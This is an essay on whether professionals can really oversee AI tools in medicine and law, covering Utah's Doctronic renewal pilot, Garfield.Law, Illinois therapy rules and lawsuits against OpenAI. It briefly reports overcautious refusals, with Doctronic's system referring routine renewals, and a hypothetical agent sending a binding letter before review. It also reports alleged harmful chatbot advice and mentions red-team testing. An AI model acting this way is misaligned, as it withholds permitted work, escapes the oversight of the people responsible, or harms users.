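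Keeping fewer records would not solve the problem. Without a record, a careful clinician has only her memory of a two-minute decision made three years earlier, and a court may hold the missing record against the clinic. Bruno's experiment with the radiologist suggests that evidence of real checking can also help a defendant whose advice turned out badly. A clinic should set its retention periods before any dispute arises, and if its records keep showing 14-second reviews, it should give its clinicians fewer transcripts to read.

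## When does "assistive tool" stop being an accurate description?

A clinic whose logs show 14-second reviews can still call its software an assistive tool. The label has legal uses, because it supports a developer's claim that doctors make the decisions and can help keep a product outside device regulation. Developers usually choose it before anyone has used the product. Whether it is accurate depends on what a professional can do in a particular case, and four questions can test that:

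- Can she see the inputs, meaning the facts the system had and how it got them?
- Can she understand the basis for the output well enough to judge it?
- Can she realistically disagree, given her time, her knowledge and what disagreement would cost her?
- Can she stop the action before it affects the client or patient?

If the answer to any of these is no, the system is doing part of the professional's job, and "assistive" is the wrong word for that case. This is a working test, which no court or regulator applies in this form. The FDA's criterion of independent review overlaps with the question about the basis, but it concerns what the developer intended rather than what a particular clinician can do in practice.

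### From a memo to an agent

An agent is a program that carries out steps itself, such as sending a letter or filing a form. The table compares a drafted memo, a tool that an employer requires its staff to use, and an agent that acts before anyone reads its work.

| | Memo for the tenant's lawyer | Tool the employer requires | Agent that acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the inputs | Yes, if she has the intake transcript | Often only some of them | Only afterwards, in a log |
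| Understand the basis | Yes, once she has read the authorities | Often not, if the output is a bare score | Only afterwards |
| Realistically disagree | Yes, if the firm gives her time | Only at some cost to herself | Too late to matter |
| Stop the action | Yes, nothing goes out until she sends it | Formally, yes | No, unless someone can undo it |

The memo passes only while the conditions in the table hold. If the firm's caseload doubles and the lawyer has three minutes for each memo, she can no longer realistically disagree with one, although the software hasn't changed.

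A required tool can stop being assistive even when every employee has the formal power to overrule it. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in *STAT* that naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and employees who strayed from it risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth called the tool a guide and said it did not use it to decide coverage, but employees who could be fired for departing from the prediction weren't free to disagree with it. These employees managed insurance coverage and did not advise patients, but a clinic could create the same pressure by counting how often each doctor rejects a model's draft.

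When an agent can act on its own, the timing of the lawyer's review is decisive. Suppose the tenant's law firm uses an agent for routine letters, and one night it replies to the landlord's solicitor, accepting a date for the tenant to move out. The next morning, her lawyer finds a log of every fact and step of reasoning behind the letter. The lawyer may understand this letter better than she understands most memos, but the landlord already has the acceptance and may hold the tenant to it. The firm could prevent this by having the agent hold its letters until a lawyer approves them. For a step that is easy to reverse, such as booking a meeting, reading the log the next morning is enough.

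A system that fails the test may still be safe. The voice-based program adjusted insulin doses without a clinician approving each change, and it did better than standard care. Its safety had to come from testing, narrow limits and monitoring instead. Calling such a system assistive wrongly implies that a professional reviews each decision.

### Can a review rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use, for example in courts and welfare offices. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some require that the human's involvement be meaningful.

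Green cites evidence suggesting that people can't do what these policies ask of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and seldom improve the result. Green argues that the policies therefore offer little protection but still make the algorithm look safe. Because an official makes the final decision, an agency can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend, and the agency and the vendor can blame the official when the tool causes harm.

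He would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead.

Defenders of professional review can reply that law and medicine differ from a welfare office. A caseworker usually has no licence to lose and can't refuse the agency's software. A lawyer who signs an unread brief can lose her licence, her client can sue her, and her insurer may ask how she checks the tool's output. These risks give her a reason to reject a bad tool and her firm a reason not to buy one.

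The reply works for court filings, where an opponent will look for mistakes. It is much weaker for private letters and portal messages, where errors are seldom discovered, and for employed doctors who must use what the hospital bought. Green's objection shows that a hospital shouldn't be able to justify a tool merely by naming a reviewer. Even in those cases, it isn't a reason for professionals to stop reviewing, because imperfect review can still prevent harm. A hospital could gather the kind of evidence Green asks for by planting errors and counting how many its doctors catch.

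### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether some medical decisions need a professional at all. Its "regulatory sandbox" lets the state set aside certain rules while a company tries out a new technology. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, an AI system made by Doctronic can renew prescriptions for Utah residents. Patients began using it around the start of 2026.

The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the drugs, about 190 in all. They include contraceptives, blood thinners and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The system may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular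 heartbeats.

A renewal costs the patient $4. Under the agreement, the patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine, and the system searches a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. She then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the blood tests that the drug requires. If her answers fit the system's guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can also refer the renewal to a doctor.

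Lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, is on the list. If the dizzy patient takes it and asks for a renewal, the system should ask about side effects and pass his case to a doctor once he mentions the dizziness. But if he feels fine that morning and thinks his stomach bug is too minor to mention, he could get another 90 days of tablets.

Human review shrinks in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, and from then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first two thresholds as applying separately to each group of medicines, which would mean much more review than the agreement requires.

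If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250 patients in the first stage, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The later samples will often miss rare errors. If the system issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, reviewers who read 5% would have only about a 39% chance of seeing any of them, and by the time they did, the patient would probably already have the tablets.

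### Who answers for a bad renewal?

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating the system and preserves any legal claim an injured patient may have. The company has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, according to Nolan's January 2026 report in *Fortune*, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*.

A doctor's name still appears on each renewal, but the state has agreed not to discipline a doctor who only served as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. This avoids the moral crumple zone, because nobody loses a licence over a decision that somebody else's software made. It also leaves the patient with no doctor to complain about, even though the prescription has a doctor's name on it.

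Suing the company could also be difficult. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of an article by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Doctronic's terms of service deny that any doctor-patient relationship exists, cap damages and require individual arbitration of disputes. The state also exempted the system from a rule that telehealth providers must keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The company must log each decision, but a patient who wants to know what went wrong may struggle to obtain the log.

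### What the pilot has found so far

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements between its system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

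*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) cites state figures from October showing that doctors agreed with the system in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. Yesil points out that agreement shows whether the system followed the protocol, not whether patients avoided harm.

Journalists obtained more detailed data. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told Perrone that the system had been overly cautious and often referred uncontroversial decisions to doctors. If that caution explains most of the requests the AI did not complete, the pilot has so far saved doctors less work than its design suggests.

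Among the renewals that doctors reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If doctors reviewed all of the nearly 600 renewals, that is a little over 2%. The company has reported no adverse events, but doctors were checking renewals before patients received them, so this doesn't show what would have happened without those checks. Ten volunteer clinicians are now examining the company's figures for the state.

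In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot without waiting for results. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. For example, someone on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

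The state refused to stop the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called the agreement a controlled test and pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. In May the state's AI office made a better argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares the pilot with usual renewals. Many clinicians renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient or looking closely at the chart. A system that asks eight sets of questions every time might well be more thorough.

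That comparison is fair, but the system may lack information that even a hurried clinician could look up. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see test results or doctors' notes, and they point out that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not see. The system can ask the patient whether she has had the test, but she may not know that the result was abnormal.

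Utah could settle much of this by randomly assigning half of the prescription renewal requests to clinicians working in the usual way and comparing patients' outcomes. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, is concerned that the pilot began with no plan for an independent evaluation. Daniel Aaron of the University of Utah's law school wants the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it to produce useful long-term information, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

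Utah has also moved on to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments based on photographs and a questionnaire. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily after the app issues them, and then reviews a sample weekly. The drugs are milder than many on Doctronic's list, but the decision is larger because the app starts a treatment that no clinician has chosen for the patient, rather than renewing one that a clinician chose.

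A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot does not settle whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought that permission, and the FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

### An English law firm built on software

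The solicitors' regulator, the SRA, took a different approach when it authorised Garfield.Law in 2025. The firm uses a language model to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder letter, work that few human solicitors could do at a profit. The SRA's rules still apply to the firm. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as any other.

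| | Doctronic in Utah | Garfield.Law in England |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Pursue an unpaid debt |
| Off limits | Controlled drugs, new drugs, changed doses | Proposing case law |
| Approval of each step | The system, after an initial period of review | The client |
| Professional review | Every case at first, then a sample | Every output at first, with sampling planned |
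| Licensing rules | The state waives some of them | All of them apply |
| Professional who answers to the regulator | Not the named prescriber, if that was the doctor's only role | The named solicitors |

Both designs limit the system to a narrow task. Garfield.Law's system is barred from proposing case law, which removes the best-known source of invented citations, and debt claims suit software because the main evidence is usually an invoice and a contract. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard, because a plumber can confirm that a customer owes him £900 but probably can't tell whether the letter has overlooked a defence.

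Authorisation shows that the SRA accepted the firm's controls, but it doesn't show that the letters are right. When the solicitors move from reading every letter to reading a sample, some clients will receive letters that no lawyer has read. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Mazur* allows sampling of routine work done by people, but nobody has established how far it extends to work done by software. The firm's arrangement still has an advantage over Utah's, because a solicitor who could lose her licence decides how large the sample should be.

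### Can software hold a licence?

The AMA has spent 2026 trying to prevent Utah's approach from spreading. Its June policy was that AI should be assistive and not autonomous. In August it published a framework insisting that doctors remain central to patient care, as Axios reported. In November it adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. In an accompanying statement, it distinguished AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine.

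The association's less restrictive October framework on AI agents requires such systems to earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. This implies that a system can have some authority, so the framework seems to accept that some software will act with less supervision. That is consistent with the November policy only if a licensed person or an institution remains answerable for what the software does.

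Some legislators disagree. Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Cicero's health policy director says opposition comes mainly from doctors' fears for their income. Doctors do have that interest, but Cicero's founder, who also co-founded the software company Palantir, has an interest in the bills passing.

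A state could test software with a doctor's licensing exams and withdraw its permission to operate. Withdrawing a doctor's licence ends a career, but a company can release a new version of its software under a new name. A state that licensed software would therefore need to hold the company and its executives accountable and require enough insurance to compensate patients. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, with the data available before launch.

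### Where there is no professional to ask

The case for letting a system work under light supervision is strongest where people would otherwise get no advice. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a report that 24 of Utah's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking her blood-pressure tablets, which raises her risk of a stroke even if no one has made an error.

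The shortage of lawyers is worse. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no legal help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A tenant who faces eviction and can't get a lawyer has to choose between a chatbot and no help. A rule that only lawyers may advise her protects her from bad advice from a chatbot, but it also leaves her without any advice.

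The argument that a tool is better than nothing depends on what would have happened without it. The tenant might have stayed quiet and kept her home because the landlord never followed through, while a chatbot might have confidently told her to withhold the rent. The argument also doesn't justify a lower standard for poor people when a better service is affordable. It is most persuasive when the task is narrow, any one error can do only limited harm, the user can easily reach a human, and someone pays when things go wrong. Garfield.Law meets these conditions fairly well. Doctronic has both blood thinners and hay fever tablets on its list, and it meets the conditions less well for the blood thinners.

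### How Illinois separates support from therapy

Illinois regulates therapists' use of AI by task. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support," which includes keeping records and therapy notes. If the AI works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must first consent in writing.

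In Illinois, a therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy are exempt.

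The law regulates treatment plans and conversations differently, and whether a therapist can step in in time helps explain why. A therapist can correct a draft plan before the client sees it, but a client in distress reads a chatbot's reply before anyone reviews it. An AI coach that talks to clients between sessions, as Grow Therapy's does, would therefore have to avoid therapeutic conversation in Illinois, which is hard when the client chooses the topic.

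The exemption for self-help creates a difficulty because a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy may have the same conversation with someone who has no therapist. The law controls professionals and products sold as therapy much better than it controls how people use ChatGPT.

### When the public asks directly

For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...* (2024), Inyoung Cheong and colleagues asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot should respond to people with legal problems. In workshops, the experts worked through realistic questions and explained what made an answer appropriate. They considered who was asking, what the question was, what the model could do, and how its answers might affect society.

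The experts were concerned about more than hallucinations. A person who tells a chatbot about her case is not protected by a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, as the ruling against Bradley Heppner later confirmed. She also lacks the protection of a lawyer's duties to avoid conflicts of interest and do competent work. The experts therefore mostly wanted models to help people sharpen their questions and collect the relevant facts, without recommending a course of action. On that view, a chatbot should ask the tenant when she moved in, explain that notice periods can depend on it, and help her prepare to talk to a lawyer, but should not tell her to stay or leave.

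This is good advice for a tenant who can afford a lawyer, but one who can't will end the conversation with a good question and no one to answer it. The experts also have a professional interest in sending people to lawyers, though their point about confidentiality doesn't depend on that interest.

Giving people direct answers may help them less than one would expect. In a study first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

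| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group, partly because they left out important details, as the dizzy patient did. The models also misread some questions, and often suggested several conditions and left people to choose between them. Two people who described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain got opposite advice, and one was told to lie down in a dark room.

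The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Current models know more and are better at asking follow-up questions, so people using them would probably do better. But the models in the study already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full description. Performance fell when people had to converse with the models, and a model that scores higher on written cases won't necessarily fix that. The researchers also replaced the people with simulated patients, who did better than the real ones. Developers who test their chatbots only on simulated patients may therefore overestimate their safety.

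### What the terms say and what people do

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its products to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI also tells users in its terms of use not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. On their own, these documents suggest that ChatGPT is for professionals and their assistants.

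OpenAI's marketing gives a different impression. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the model its best yet for health questions, and a woman with cancer described on stage how ChatGPT had helped her decide whether to have radiotherapy after her doctors disagreed. In January 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records. It said the product was designed to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also said more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

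Medical disclaimers have become rare in models' answers. Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested successive models with medical questions and found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Readers may have ignored the disclaimers anyway, and a model that tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance helps more than one that adds the same disclaimer to every reply. But the main statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor is now in documents that few users open.

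Calling such a product assistive also changes the meaning of the word. The four questions are about what a professional can do, and here no professional is involved. The product assists the patient, who often can't judge the basis of the advice. A disclaimer advising patients to consult a doctor doesn't provide access to one.

Companies can face legal action for overstating what their products can do. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. In 2025 the commission finalised an order that required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. California has since made it illegal for developers of AI systems to use titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

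### Unlicensed practice in court

Every American state forbids people to practise law or medicine without a licence. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life tried to apply that ban to a chatbot by suing OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. A woman had settled a disability benefits claim against the insurer. According to the complaint, she later doubted her lawyer's advice that the settlement was final, and asked ChatGPT whether he was misleading her. She then dismissed him and tried to reopen the case with dozens of filings drafted using ChatGPT.

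Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement contract and helping the woman to abuse the court process. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop ChatGPT from giving legal help in Illinois. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

The insurer's best point is that ChatGPT allegedly went beyond explaining the law by applying it to one person's facts and drafting her court papers, which is what a lawyer does. OpenAI can answer that people have a right to represent themselves and to use tools when they do. Judge Patti's remark in *Warner* that such programs are "tools, not persons" would help OpenAI, because a tool can't practise law. But OpenAI runs the tool and earns money from it, so a court could still treat the company as the one giving advice.

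In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms, amounted to unlicensed practice of law. The legislature reversed the result within months by exempting software with a clear statement that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. A disclaimer can therefore determine whether software counts as unlicensed practice in Texas, but the legislators were thinking of programs that fill in forms when they wrote the exemption, rather than programs that might tell a client her lawyer is wrong.

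Nippon Life is also an odd plaintiff in the Chicago case, because licensing laws exist mainly to protect the person who receives the advice, and that person isn't suing. An injunction would protect the company from pointless filings, but it would also stop the tenant from asking ChatGPT what a notice period is.

State governments have brought broader cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

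A state that accuses a company of misdescribing its product has to prove what the company told the public and what the product did. The court need not decide whether software can practise a profession. A sentence in the terms of use telling people to see a doctor would be one piece of evidence, and the court could weigh it against the launch event, the advertisements and the answers people received.
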